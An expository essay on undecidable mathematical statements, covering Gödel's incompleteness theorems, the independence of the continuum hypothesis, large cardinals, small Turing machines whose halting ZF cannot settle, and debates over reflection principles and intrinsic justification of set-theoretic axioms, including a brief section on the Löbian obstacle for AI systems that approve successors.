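# How to Form Beliefs About Undecidable Mathematical Statements

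## What makes a statement undecidable, and what kinds are there?

In mathematical logic, a statement is undecidable, or independent, relative to a list of axioms if those axioms neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such statements exist for every consistent list of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a computer could write out. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, which is undecidable from the standard axioms of mathematics. Many mathematicians still ask whether undecidable statements are true. Their answers must rest on something other than a proof from the accepted axioms, and set theorists and philosophers have long disagreed over what that could be. The room for disagreement depends on the kind of statement. Some undecidable statements have consequences for what a computer program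 will do, but the continuum hypothesis has none beyond those of the standard axioms.

### Theories, proofs and models

A formal theory is a list of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check proofs. A proof is a finite sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Its axioms cover adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it so does the next, then every number has it. ZFC, short for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the standard theory of sets. Sets can stand in for numbers, functions and spaces, so mathematicians can translate nearly everything they do into ZFC. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

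A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. The usual way to establish consistency is to describe a model, a collection of objects in which all the axioms are true. The rules of inference preserve truth, so a theory cannot prove a statement that is false in one of its models. To show that a statement is independent of the axioms, one can therefore find one model of them where the statement holds and another where it fails.

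In the nineteenth century, geometers showed that Euclid's parallel postulate is independent of his other axioms by reinterpreting the terms. Henri Poincaré, for instance, took "the plane" to mean the inside of a circle and "line" to mean certain arcs within it. Under that reading, the parallel postulate fails and the other axioms still hold. The postulate follows trivially from Euclid's full list of axioms because it is one of them, so nobody considers it a deep mystery.

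### Gödel's two theorems

J. Barkley Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a computer can list leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted. The theorem needs the condition about listing because the set of all true arithmetical statements is a complete theory, as Cheng (2026) points out in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*. No computer can list that set, so nobody can use it to check a proof.

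According to the second theorem, no consistent theory T of the kind just described can prove its own consistency. We can state T's consistency in arithmetic because proofs are finite strings of symbols, which we can number. The statement, which logicians write Con(T), is "no whole number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of T."

A short way to prove both results uses a computer program that appears as an example in the survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009). Let M be a program that works through all the proofs of T, one after another, and stops if it ever finds a proof of "M never stops". (By a standard theorem about computation, a program can refer to its own code.) Suppose M did stop. Then T would prove that M never stops. But a run that ends is a finite calculation, and any finite calculation can be written out as a proof in T, so T would also prove that M stops, and would therefore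 be inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, M runs forever and T has no proof that it does.

T could still prove the false statement "M stops". Gödel ruled out the corresponding case by assuming somewhat more than consistency. Rosser found a different statement for which consistency is enough.

The second theorem follows because the argument about M is elementary reasoning about finite strings, which one can formalise in T. So T proves "if T is consistent, then M never stops". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove that M never stops, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

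Con(PA) is undecidable in PA, but a stronger theory can settle it. *Independence and Large Cardinals* (Koellner, 2010) describes the remedy Gödel proposed in 1931, which was to move up from the whole numbers to sets of whole numbers. The resulting theory, second-order arithmetic, proves Con(PA). It does not prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues at each higher order.

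Computer scientists use the word "undecidable" differently. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) distinguishes their sense from independence, which is a property of a single statement relative to some axioms. In computer science, a decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, and it is undecidable if no algorithm answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program eventually stops. A single yes-or-no question can never be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that just prints YES or one that just prints NO answers it correctly.

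The two senses of "undecidable" are connected. Suppose ZFC proved the correct answer to every question of the form "does this program stop?" and never proved a wrong one. Then an algorithm could solve the halting problem by searching through ZFC's proofs until it found the answer, but Alan Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. So some of these questions must be independent of ZFC, or ZFC gets some of them wrong. An algorithm may still exist where a proof does not. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) shows this for a property of quantum systems.

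### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. Cantor proved that the real numbers (the points on a line) outnumber the whole numbers. Set theorists call the infinite sizes, in order, ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, where ℵ₀ is the size of the whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that no size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers, or equivalently, that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. David Hilbert put CH first on his 1900 list of problems.

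Koellner, in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, describes the two results that together showed the continuum hypothesis (CH) to be independent of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC does not refute CH by building a model in which CH holds. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC does not prove CH either, using a model in which it fails.

Set theorists picture the universe of sets as growing in stages, starting from nothing. Each new stage contains all the subsets of the stage before, and after infinitely many stages one gathers up everything so far and continues. Gödel restricted each new stage to the subsets that a formula can define from the sets already present. He called the resulting sets constructible, and their universe L. All the axioms of ZFC hold in L, and so does CH, because L has only ℵ₁ real numbers. Each of them appears at a stage with only countably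 many stages before it, there are ℵ₁ such stages, and each contributes countably many sets. If ZFC refuted CH, CH would be false in L too, and ZFC would contradict itself.

Cohen needed a model with more real numbers. He could not add any to the universe of sets, which already contains every set. But for any finite selection of ZFC's axioms, there is a countable model M in which they hold, as *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022) explains. Since M is countable, it lacks most real numbers. Cohen's technique, called forcing, adds ℵ₂ new ones (with ℵ₂ interpreted in M). He specified them by finite pieces of information, each of which fixes finitely many digits of finitely many new numbers, and he chose the numbers to have no pattern that these pieces did not force on them. That let him work out from inside M which statements would hold in the enlarged model. The axioms still hold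 there. ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ also remain different sizes, which takes more care to prove because adding sets can create new pairings that make two sizes equal. The enlarged model therefore has at least ℵ₂ real numbers, and CH is false in it. A proof of CH from ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, and one could choose M so that all of them held in the enlarged model, where CH is false.

These theorems concern what follows from ZFC. They are silent on whether CH is true, and set theorists have argued on both sides.

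### Large cardinals

The natural response to incompleteness is to add axioms, and the most studied candidates are large cardinal axioms. Each asserts that there is an infinity so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove it exists.

The simplest example is an inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size κ that cannot be reached from below in either of two ways. If a set is smaller than κ, the set of all its subsets is also smaller than κ. Combining fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, also gives a set smaller than κ. The infinity of the whole numbers has the same relation to the finite numbers, but it is countable.

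If the construction of the universe stops at stage κ, the sets built so far form a model of ZFC, because the operations the axioms call for never produce a set outside the collection. So ZFC together with "there is an inaccessible cardinal" proves that ZFC has a model and is therefore consistent. Blackadar and Farah (2026) observe in *Set-theoretic absoluteness for analysts and separable C*-algebras without Choice* that, by Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory is strictly stronger than ZFC. Set theorists have since defined much larger cardinals, and a stronger axiom in the series generally proves that the weaker ones are consistent.

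### Vertical and horizontal independence

Logicians compare the strength of theories by generalising Poincaré's trick with the circle. A theory S is interpretable in a theory T, written S ≤ T, if some translation turns every theorem of S into a theorem of T. If each is interpretable in the other, they are equally strong, written S ≡ T. If S is interpretable in T but not vice versa, T is stronger, written S < T.

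Koellner (2011), in *Large Cardinals and Determinacy*, uses this scale to distinguish two kinds of independence. A statement φ is vertically independent of T if adding it makes the theory stronger:

T < T + φ

Con(PA) stands in this relation to PA, and the existence of an inaccessible cardinal stands in it to ZFC (assuming in each case that the larger theory is consistent). Denying Con(PA) brings no such gain, since PA + ¬Con(PA) is exactly as strong as PA. Horizontal independence is the case where neither the statement nor its negation adds strength:

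T + φ ≡ T ≡ T + ¬φ

CH is horizontally independent of ZFC. Gödel's L provides the translation for CH, and Cohen's forcing provides the one for its negation.

Vertical independence also affects statements that weren't devised to talk about consistency. In the 1920s, analysts wanted to know whether every projective set has a well-defined length. (The projective sets are the sets of real numbers obtained from simple ones by repeatedly taking shadows and complements.) The answer in L is no, so a negative answer adds no strength to ZFC. Saharon Shelah proved in 1984 that a positive answer implies the consistency of ZFC. Its strength matches that of an inaccessible cardinal, even though the question doesn't appear to be about enormous infinities.

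One can also construct statements for which both the statement and its negation add strength, but Koellner reports no natural example. The theories that arise in ordinary mathematical work seem to line up in a single order of strength, even when they come from unrelated fields and contradict one another. Nobody has proved that this observed pattern must hold, and it fails badly for theories that logicians construct on purpose.

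The two kinds of independence give rise to two problems, which Koellner calls the problem of consistency and the problem of selection. The problem of consistency is to determine how far up the scale the theories remain free of contradiction. Contradiction is a real possibility. William Reinhardt once proposed an axiom at the very top of the large cardinal series, and Kenneth Kunen soon proved that it contradicts ZFC. The problem of selection is to choose among theories of equal strength. For example, ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH are both consistent if ZFC is, so consistency cannot be a reason to prefer one of them. Pluralists hold that at some levels no theory is more correct than its rivals.

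### When independence implies truth

For one class of statements, knowing that a statement is independent gives us information about whether it is true. These are checkable-instance statements, which logicians call Π₁. They have the form "every whole number has property P", where a computer can test any given number for P. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It was still open in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version in which the two summands need only have an odd number of prime factors, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026). Con(T) is another example, since a computer can test whether a given number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

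If a checkable-instance statement is independent of PA, it is true. Suppose it were false. Then some number k lacks the property P. A finite calculation shows this, and any finite calculation can be written out as a proof in PA. So PA proves that k lacks P, and therefore refutes the statement. But PA does not refute a statement that is independent of it.

The argument does not work for CH, because a counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers of intermediate size, and no finite calculation could certify that a set is one. Koellner writes that the independence of such statements does not imply their truth.

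It also follows that some consistent theories prove false statements about the whole numbers. If PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA), even though the added axiom is false. This theory's models contain all the ordinary numbers plus objects larger than all of them. One of these objects satisfies the formal definition of "codes a proof of 0 = 1" but doesn't correspond to any actual proof.

Showing that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would establish that it is true, but it would save no work, because a proof that PA does not refute the conjecture already contains a proof of the conjecture. Similarly, to know that Con(PA) is independent of PA, one must first know that PA is consistent. How far accepting PA entitles someone to believe that it is consistent is a harder question, on which Löb's theorem bears. Cheng develops the point using arithmetical statements, devised by Harvey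 Friedman, that cannot be proved without large cardinal axioms. On Cheng's view, the justification for accepting an independent arithmetical statement comes in degrees and depends on how much set theory is needed to prove it. This seems right as an account of what people are in a position to know, but it does not affect the conditional result that a checkable-instance statement is true if it is independent.

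### A machine that searches for a contradiction

Every checkable-instance statement corresponds to a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn and halts at the first failure. The statement is true exactly if the program runs forever. To compare the sizes of such programs, researchers write them as Turing machines, which have a finite number of states and read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) mentions a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 744-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so the 744-state machine never halts.

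A similar machine for set theory works through the proofs of ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's constructible universe, L, shows that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so the same machine also works for ZFC. If these theories are consistent, the machine runs forever, but neither theory can prove that it does.

Such a machine can be small. In May 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, which had 7,910 states. By August 2025, the smallest known had 432. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, partly with help from ChatGPT, to 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to write a computer-checked verification. A table of 430 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol, describes the machine completely.

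The machine also limits what ZF can prove about a simple numerical function. Let S(n) be the longest finite run of any n-state machine that starts on a blank tape. If ZF proved the value of S(215), one could, in principle, run the contradiction-hunting machine for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would, and ZF would have proved its own consistency. A consistent ZF therefore cannot determine the value of S(215), even though S(215) is a definite whole number. Aaronson makes this argument for an arbitrary machine of this kind in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Researchers have proved that S(5) is 47,176,870, which required analysing 181,385,789 machines. The smallest n for which ZF cannot determine S(n) is therefore between 6 and 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

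### Which axioms bear on what computers do

Strength, in the sense of interpretability, measures how much a theory proves about programs that never halt. By a theorem of Steven Orey and Petr Hájek, for theories that include PA and satisfy some mild conditions, S ≤ T exactly when T proves every checkable-instance statement that S proves.

Large cardinal axioms therefore have new consequences in arithmetic. ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves Con(ZFC), and hence that the 215-state machine never halts, which ZFC alone does not prove. Axioms for larger cardinals settle whether further machines halt. Running a machine could refute these consequences. If the 215-state machine halted, ZFC would be inconsistent, and so would ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal. But running it for any length of time without a halt would not prove that it never halts.

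CH adds no new arithmetical theorems to ZFC. Suppose someone proves an arithmetical statement from ZFC + CH. All the axioms of ZFC + CH hold in L, so the statement holds in L. But L contains the same whole numbers as the full universe, with the same addition and multiplication, so the statement is true in the full universe too, and ZFC can prove it without CH. The negation of CH adds no arithmetical theorems either, because forcing can make CH false by adding new sets of whole numbers without adding new whole numbers. The argument from L also shows that any arithmetical theorem of ZFC is already a theorem of ZF, which lacks the axiom of choice. Blackadar and Farah recommend a stronger result of this type, Joseph Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem, to working analysts, who can use choice or CH to find a proof and then use the theorem to show that the result can be proved without them.

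ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH therefore prove the same arithmetical statements, including those about which programs halt, so no computation could be evidence for one over the other.

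## Should a reasoner that trusts its axioms also believe they are consistent?

Anyone who accepts the axioms of PA presumably takes them to be true of the whole numbers. True axioms cannot lead to a contradiction, so it seems they must also accept Con(PA), although PA does not prove it. This is the easiest case of belief in an undecidable statement, because accepting the axioms already appears to provide a reason for the belief.

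The implicit commitment thesis is the claim that accepting a theory T commits a reasoner to further statements, such as Con(T), that T does not prove. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) quotes the logician Volker Halbach, who wrote in 2011 that many logicians find it odd, or even incoherent, to accept a theory without believing it consistent. Halbach has since become a critic of the thesis.

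### From consistency to truth

Consistency is a weak guarantee, since a consistent theory such as PA + ¬Con(PA) can prove falsehoods. Someone who trusts T expects whatever T proves to be true. Logicians call principles to this effect reflection principles, and Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, sets out a ladder of them, roughly in order of strength:

- Consistency, Con(T): T does not prove 0 = 1.
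- Local reflection: "if T proves φ, then φ", with one axiom for each statement φ.
- Uniform reflection: "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)", with one axiom for each property φ.
- Global reflection: "every statement that T proves is true", as a single axiom.

Con(T) is the case of local reflection where φ is 0 = 1. Global reflection needs a new word, "true", and axioms for it, because Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements. If it could, one could construct a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that it is untrue.

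Brauer argues, without using the notion of truth, for local reflection, the principle that if T proves φ, then φ. Call a statement mathematically certain for someone who has no mathematical grounds to doubt it. Grounds for doubting a theorem are also grounds for doubting the axioms it follows from. Suppose a person is certain of T's axioms but doubts an instance of local reflection. Doubting it requires a plausible scenario in which T proves φ and φ fails. One of T's axioms would also fail in that scenario, but the person has no grounds to doubt any of them. The argument assumes that the person knows T under a description of its axioms that they recognise and accept.

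Brauer does not expect this argument to extend to theories that are much less than certain. For consistency, elementary probability still gives a lower bound. If the axioms are all true, the theory is consistent, so someone with credence 0.95 that the axioms of PA are all true should have credence of at least 0.95 in Con(PA).

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive uniform reflection from two assumptions. The first is that if a simple procedure converts every proof in one theory into a proof in another, accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of the first. The second is that if a very weak theory can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T brings a commitment to "every number has φ". For any particular numbers k and n, if k codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then T proves φ(n) by that very proof, and otherwise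 T proves that k codes no such proof. Either way, T proves "if k codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". A simple procedure can therefore convert proofs that use these statements as extra axioms into proofs in T, so by the first assumption, accepting T brings all the commitments of the enlarged theory. By the second assumption, these include the generalisation over all k and n, which is uniform reflection. A critic has to reject one of the assumptions, and the obvious candidate is the second, which goes from all the instances to the generalisation.

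### Objections to the thesis

Walter Dean objects that some philosophies of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. William Tait identified finitism, which restricts mathematics to reasoning about finite objects, with a weak fragment of PA called primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Daniel Isaacson held that PA exhausts purely arithmetical truth. Neither view can justify its theory's consistency statement. Brauer replies that the thesis does not apply to Tait's finitist, who accepts the principles of PRA but has no description of PRA as a whole to recognise and endorse. Brauer concedes that the thesis does not hold in full generality, because Isaacson's position is a counterexample.

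Nicolai and Piazza take a middle position in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2019). They hold that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed core of claims, including that its axioms are true, and that any further commitments depend on why the person accepts it.

Halbach worries that reflection can lead from a reasonable theory to a contradiction. A crude example is PA + ¬Con(PA), which contradicts its own consistency statement, but hardly anyone would call that theory reasonable. Halbach's better example adds to PA a predicate "true" that behaves as expected with "not", "and" and "every", even for sentences that themselves contain "true". The resulting theory proves no false arithmetic. We can then add global reflection for this theory, then for the enlarged theory, and so on. Every finite stage is still correct about arithmetic. But the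 union of all the finite stages proves of some property that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, and also that some number lacks it. One more round of reflection produces an outright contradiction.

Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion" in which people assume a structure that the axioms describe, or a theory of truth, use it to piece together an informal proof that the axioms are sound, and then forget that they used it. This seems right, but it matters little for PA, because most people who accept PA have a conception of the whole numbers on which its axioms are true. It matters more for someone who accepts a theory only because it is useful, since usefulness alone does not supply the premise that the axioms are true.

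### Repeating the step

If a person who accepts T should accept Con(T), the same reasoning applies to T + Con(T), and so on. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when one continues without end, in what he called ordinal logics. Ordinals extend counting past the finite: after 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on, always without any infinite descending sequence. Turing's construction, in the form given by Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, is:

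T₀ = T

T₍α+1₎ = T₍α₎ + Con(T₍α₎)

T₍λ₎ = all the earlier theories combined, when λ is a limit such as ω

Turing proved that for every true checkable-instance statement φ, some version of this construction starting from PA proves φ at stage ω + 1. This looks like a way to discover every such truth by repeatedly adding the claim that the axioms one already trusts are consistent.

The words "some version" matter because arithmetic can refer to an infinite theory only through a program that lists its axioms, and many programs list the same axioms. In Turing's construction, the program depends on the notation chosen for the ordinal. Roughly, one picks a program that lists the axioms of T₍ω₎ in the normal way while testing φ on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that adds 0 = 1 to the list if φ ever fails. Since φ is true, the program lists exactly the right axioms. But the statement "the theory listed by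 this program is consistent" implies φ, because a counterexample to φ would have put 0 = 1 among the axioms. To know that the program lists only the axioms of T₍ω₎, one must already know φ. Trusting PA is therefore no reason to accept the consistency statement in this form. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value".

In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true arithmetical statement by adding uniform reflection at each step instead of consistency. The information again comes from the notation, as a short proof in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) shows. Given an arithmetical statement φ, they construct a computable ordering that has no infinite descent if and only if φ is true. Repeating uniform reflection along the ordering proves that induction along it is valid, and φ follows. But we have reason to trust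 the stages only if the ordering has no infinite descent, and establishing that is as hard as establishing φ.

The number of steps doesn't measure how difficult a statement is to prove either. Pakhomov and colleagues show that an ordering of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough to prove any true statement with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for every" and "there exists", beginning with "for every". The twin prime conjecture says that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. If it is true, an ordering of length ω + 1 is enough to prove it, provided the ordering is described in the right way.

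Walsh points out that nobody has a precise definition of "natural" notations, which is an obstacle to getting the same results from them alone. As a safeguard, logicians can require an earlier stage to prove that an ordering has no infinite descent before they repeat reflection along it. According to Halbach, this restricted process, starting from PA and adding a truth predicate at each step, stops at an ordinal called Γ₀. A computer can list all the resulting axioms, so by Gödel's theorem they too leave some arithmetical statements undecided.

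### Löb's theorem

Each stage of these progressions proves that the earlier stages are consistent, but not that it is consistent itself. A 1955 theorem of Martin Löb shows that this is unavoidable. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

To prove this, suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Then T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ. T also proves, by elementary reasoning, that if T + ¬φ were inconsistent, T would prove φ. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

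A theory T can prove an instance of local reflection, "if T proves S, then S", only when it already proves S. If T proved every instance, it would prove the one for 0 = 1, and so would prove 0 = 1. A reasoner who works in T can move to a stronger theory that includes reflection for T, but cannot consistently adopt a theory that includes reflection for itself for every statement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 how this affects an AI system that must approve a successor. Suppose the system takes an action only when it can prove in T that the action is safe, and its successor would work the same way. To approve the successor, the original must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. Since the successor will do b only if T proves that b is safe, the original must prove that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only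 for actions it can prove safe directly, but a successor is meant to make decisions that the original has not worked out. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. The original could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if T proves that theory sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch results on when expected-utility maximisers would preserve their own properties.

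### A probabilistic truth predicate

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a system to describe its own beliefs almost exactly, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They replace "true" by a function P that assigns each statement a probability, in a language that can talk about P itself. They require that, for all rational numbers a and b,

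if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In other words, P assigns probability 1 to every correct statement that one of its own values lies strictly between two given bounds.

A liar sentence shows why the bounds must be strict. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < ½". If P(G) were below ½, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and hence to G, a contradiction. If P(G) were above ½, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and hence 0 to G, also a contradiction. So P(G) is exactly ½. The principle then requires P to assign probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower margin around ½, but it avoids the paradox by leaving uncertain whether P(G) is below ½.

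The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute P, so the result is only a partial answer for a system that has to run on a computer. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains a later construction, logical inductors, which are computable and eventually have accurate beliefs about their own probabilities.

### The evidence for consistency

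Reflection passes on whatever confidence a person has in the axioms. Someone who doubts PA needs other evidence that it is consistent.

Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent uses the ordinals below ε₀, the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. In a later version, Gentzen assigned such an ordinal to each proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would therefore produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. Walsh reports that nearly everyone regards the rest of the argument as finitistically acceptable, so the proof's acceptability depends mainly on the claim that there is no infinite descent below ε₀, which PA cannot prove.

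Gentzen's proof helps a doubter who finds the claim about ε₀ more secure than PA's axioms. The explicit description of his ordering matters because one can study it without assuming the result. Walsh recounts that Georg Kreisel showed how to prove any reasonable theory consistent by induction along a sufficiently artificial description of ω, but such a proof is as empty as Turing's.

Mathematicians have also used PA and ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. But other systems have turned out to be inconsistent. Bertrand Russell refuted Frege's in 1902, and in 1935 Stephen Kleene and Rosser refuted the logic that Alonzo Church had published in 1932. Rosser also found a contradiction in the system of Willard Van Orman Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) within two years. In 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from Per Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory, which had a type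 of all types, including itself. Large cardinal axioms can fail too. Koellner describes a common template for the larger ones, which asserts that there is a mapping, other than the identity, from the universe of sets into some class M that preserves the truth of every statement. Reinhardt's axiom from the late 1960s took M to be the whole universe, and Kunen refuted it in 1971.

These cases show that able logicians can publish inconsistent axioms, but also that when such systems attracted experts, the contradictions were found within a few years. This makes a century without a known contradiction stronger evidence of consistency. It does not rule out a contradiction whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down. Brauer mentions Rohit Parikh's "almost consistent" theories, which are inconsistent only through proofs of this length. We cannot distinguish them from consistent theories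 by experience, although they may be equally reliable for practical purposes.

### Is inductive evidence enough?

In *The price of mathematical scepticism*, Levy (2022) argues that only proof or intuition can justify a mathematical belief, so a theory's good track record is no basis for believing it consistent. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, but Levy still declines to believe that it holds for the next even number. Levy treats consistency the same way, because "no proof in this theory ends in 0 = 1" is also a claim about a great many finite objects. Levy also uses Joel David Hamkins's example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, many clever people had failed to refute its negation, yet the negation turned out to be inconsistent with the standard axioms.

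Levy then argues that one must accept an intuition fully or discard it. The intuition of an arbitrary function supports third-order arithmetic (the theory of whole numbers, sets of them, and sets of those sets), but it also implies that the axiom of choice is true and that CH is either true or false. According to Levy, anyone who doubts either of these should also doubt that third-order arithmetic is consistent, where "doubt" means only a lack of belief.

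The natural reply is that belief comes in degrees. Yuan points out that mathematicians routinely judge how likely conjectures are to be true, and estimate the chance that a large number N is prime as about 1/ln N before testing it. In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes. Experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture and found independent evidence for the broader one. They then came to believe both, and Grigori Perelman later proved them.

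Fermat's Last Theorem supports this reply better than it supports Levy. Before Wiles's proof, mathematicians had verified the theorem for all exponents up to four million, and most expected it to be true, so the inductive evidence as a whole favored the correct answer. Levy also sets aside the objection that trusting a proof checked by someone else or by a computer relies on induction. This is a large exception, because much of what mathematicians believe because of proofs depends on such trust.

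Levy's argument is more persuasive against near-certainty. Thinking that ZFC describes a real universe of sets gives someone a reason to believe it is consistent, so a person who denies that it does should be less confident. Confidence in consistency should also never rise with a theory's strength, because if a stronger theory is consistent, so is a weaker one. Levy lists logicians who doubted the consistency of theories of different strengths. Jack Silver doubted that third-order arithmetic is consistent, Gentzen doubted second-order arithmetic, and Reuben Goodstein doubted PA. Edward Nelson doubted even PRA. In 2011 Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, but he withdrew it within days, after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found an error.

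## Can an axiom be justified by the concept of set alone?

Believing that ZFC is consistent gives no reason to prefer the continuum hypothesis (CH) to its negation. Deciding between them requires a new axiom and a reason to accept it. Gödel distinguished two kinds of reason in an essay on Cantor's problem, published in 1947 and revised in 1964. An axiom is justified extrinsically by its consequences, and intrinsically if it only spells out what the concept of set already contains.

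Gödel's examples were large cardinal axioms. In 1947 he described the axioms for the smaller large cardinals as a natural continuation of the existing ones, and in 1964 he wrote that they "only unfold the content of the concept of set". *Which Axioms of Set Theory Are Intrinsically Justified?* (McCallum, 2017) quotes a footnote in which Gödel made an exception for several stronger axioms, including the one for measurable cardinals, because it was not yet clear that the concept of set implies them.

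### Self-evidence

Koellner (2008), in *On Reflection Principles*, distinguishes intrinsic justification from self-evidence. A concept may justify an axiom that isn't obvious, because the argument from one to the other may be long. For example, the concept of a whole number supports induction for every meaningful property, including properties that involve the word "true". If we add that word to PA, with basic axioms for it and induction for the new properties, we get a theory that proves Con(PA). So Con(PA) has an intrinsic justification, but we need an argument to see that it does. Gödel remarked that one must develop a good deal of set theory just to understand the axioms of infinity.

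In the 1964 essay, Gödel also wrote that we have something like a perception of sets, because "the axioms force themselves upon us as being true". This idea is closer to self-evidence. Muñoz Pérez (2025), in *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory*, warns against relying on it because we have no way to study how an axiom forces itself on people, so the method can be criticized as purely subjective.

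The best-known failure of an apparently evident principle is Frege's Basic Law V, which states that two concepts F and G have the same extension exactly when they apply to the same things:

ext(F) = ext(G) if and only if, for every x, F(x) ↔ G(x)

Frege assumed that every concept has an extension, which is roughly the set of things the concept applies to. Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that does not apply to it", and let r be the extension of R. If R does not apply to r, then r is the extension of a concept that does not apply to it, so R does apply to r. If R applies to r, then r is the extension of some concept F that does not apply to r. But F and R have the same extension, so by Law V they apply to the same things, and R does not apply to r.

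After Russell found the contradiction, Frege wrote that he had always thought Law V less evident than his other laws. *The iterative conception of set* (Boolos 1971) calls the idea behind Law V the naive conception. The argument for it is that a predicate either applies to a thing or does not, so there must be a set of the things to which it applies. Boolos grants that this argument "has great force", although its conclusion is inconsistent. An intrinsic justification is therefore conclusive only if the underlying concept is coherent, and a concept can seem natural without being coherent.

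### The iterative conception

Most set theorists now replace the naive conception with the iterative conception, in which sets are formed in stages and each stage adds all possible collections of earlier things. A set's members must exist before the set does, so no set belongs to itself and there is no set of all sets, which blocks Russell's argument. Boolos maintains that this conception has a motivation independent of the paradoxes, since it is odd to suppose that a set could be one of the things we gather to make it. But he defends its consistency by appealing to more than fifty years of experience with the theories based on it, which is inductive evidence and does not come from the concept of set.

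Boolos wrote down axioms about stages and derived axioms of set theory from them. The table gives the result for each axiom of ZFC.

| Axiom | What it asserts | Support from the stages |
|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | Sets with the same members are identical | None, but Boolos considers it true by meaning if anything is |
| Foundation | No chain of members of members goes down forever | Members form before the set |
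| Pairing | Any a and b have a set {a, b} | It forms just after both exist |
| Union | The members of a set's members form a set | They all exist before the original set |
| Separation | The members of a set that meet a given condition form a set | They all exist before the original set |
| Power Set | All the subsets of a set form a set | Every subset exists by the stage at which the set forms |
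| Infinity | There is an infinite set | The picture includes a stage after stages 0, 1, 2, … |
| Replacement | If a rule assigns a set to each member of a set, the assigned sets form a set | Not derivable |
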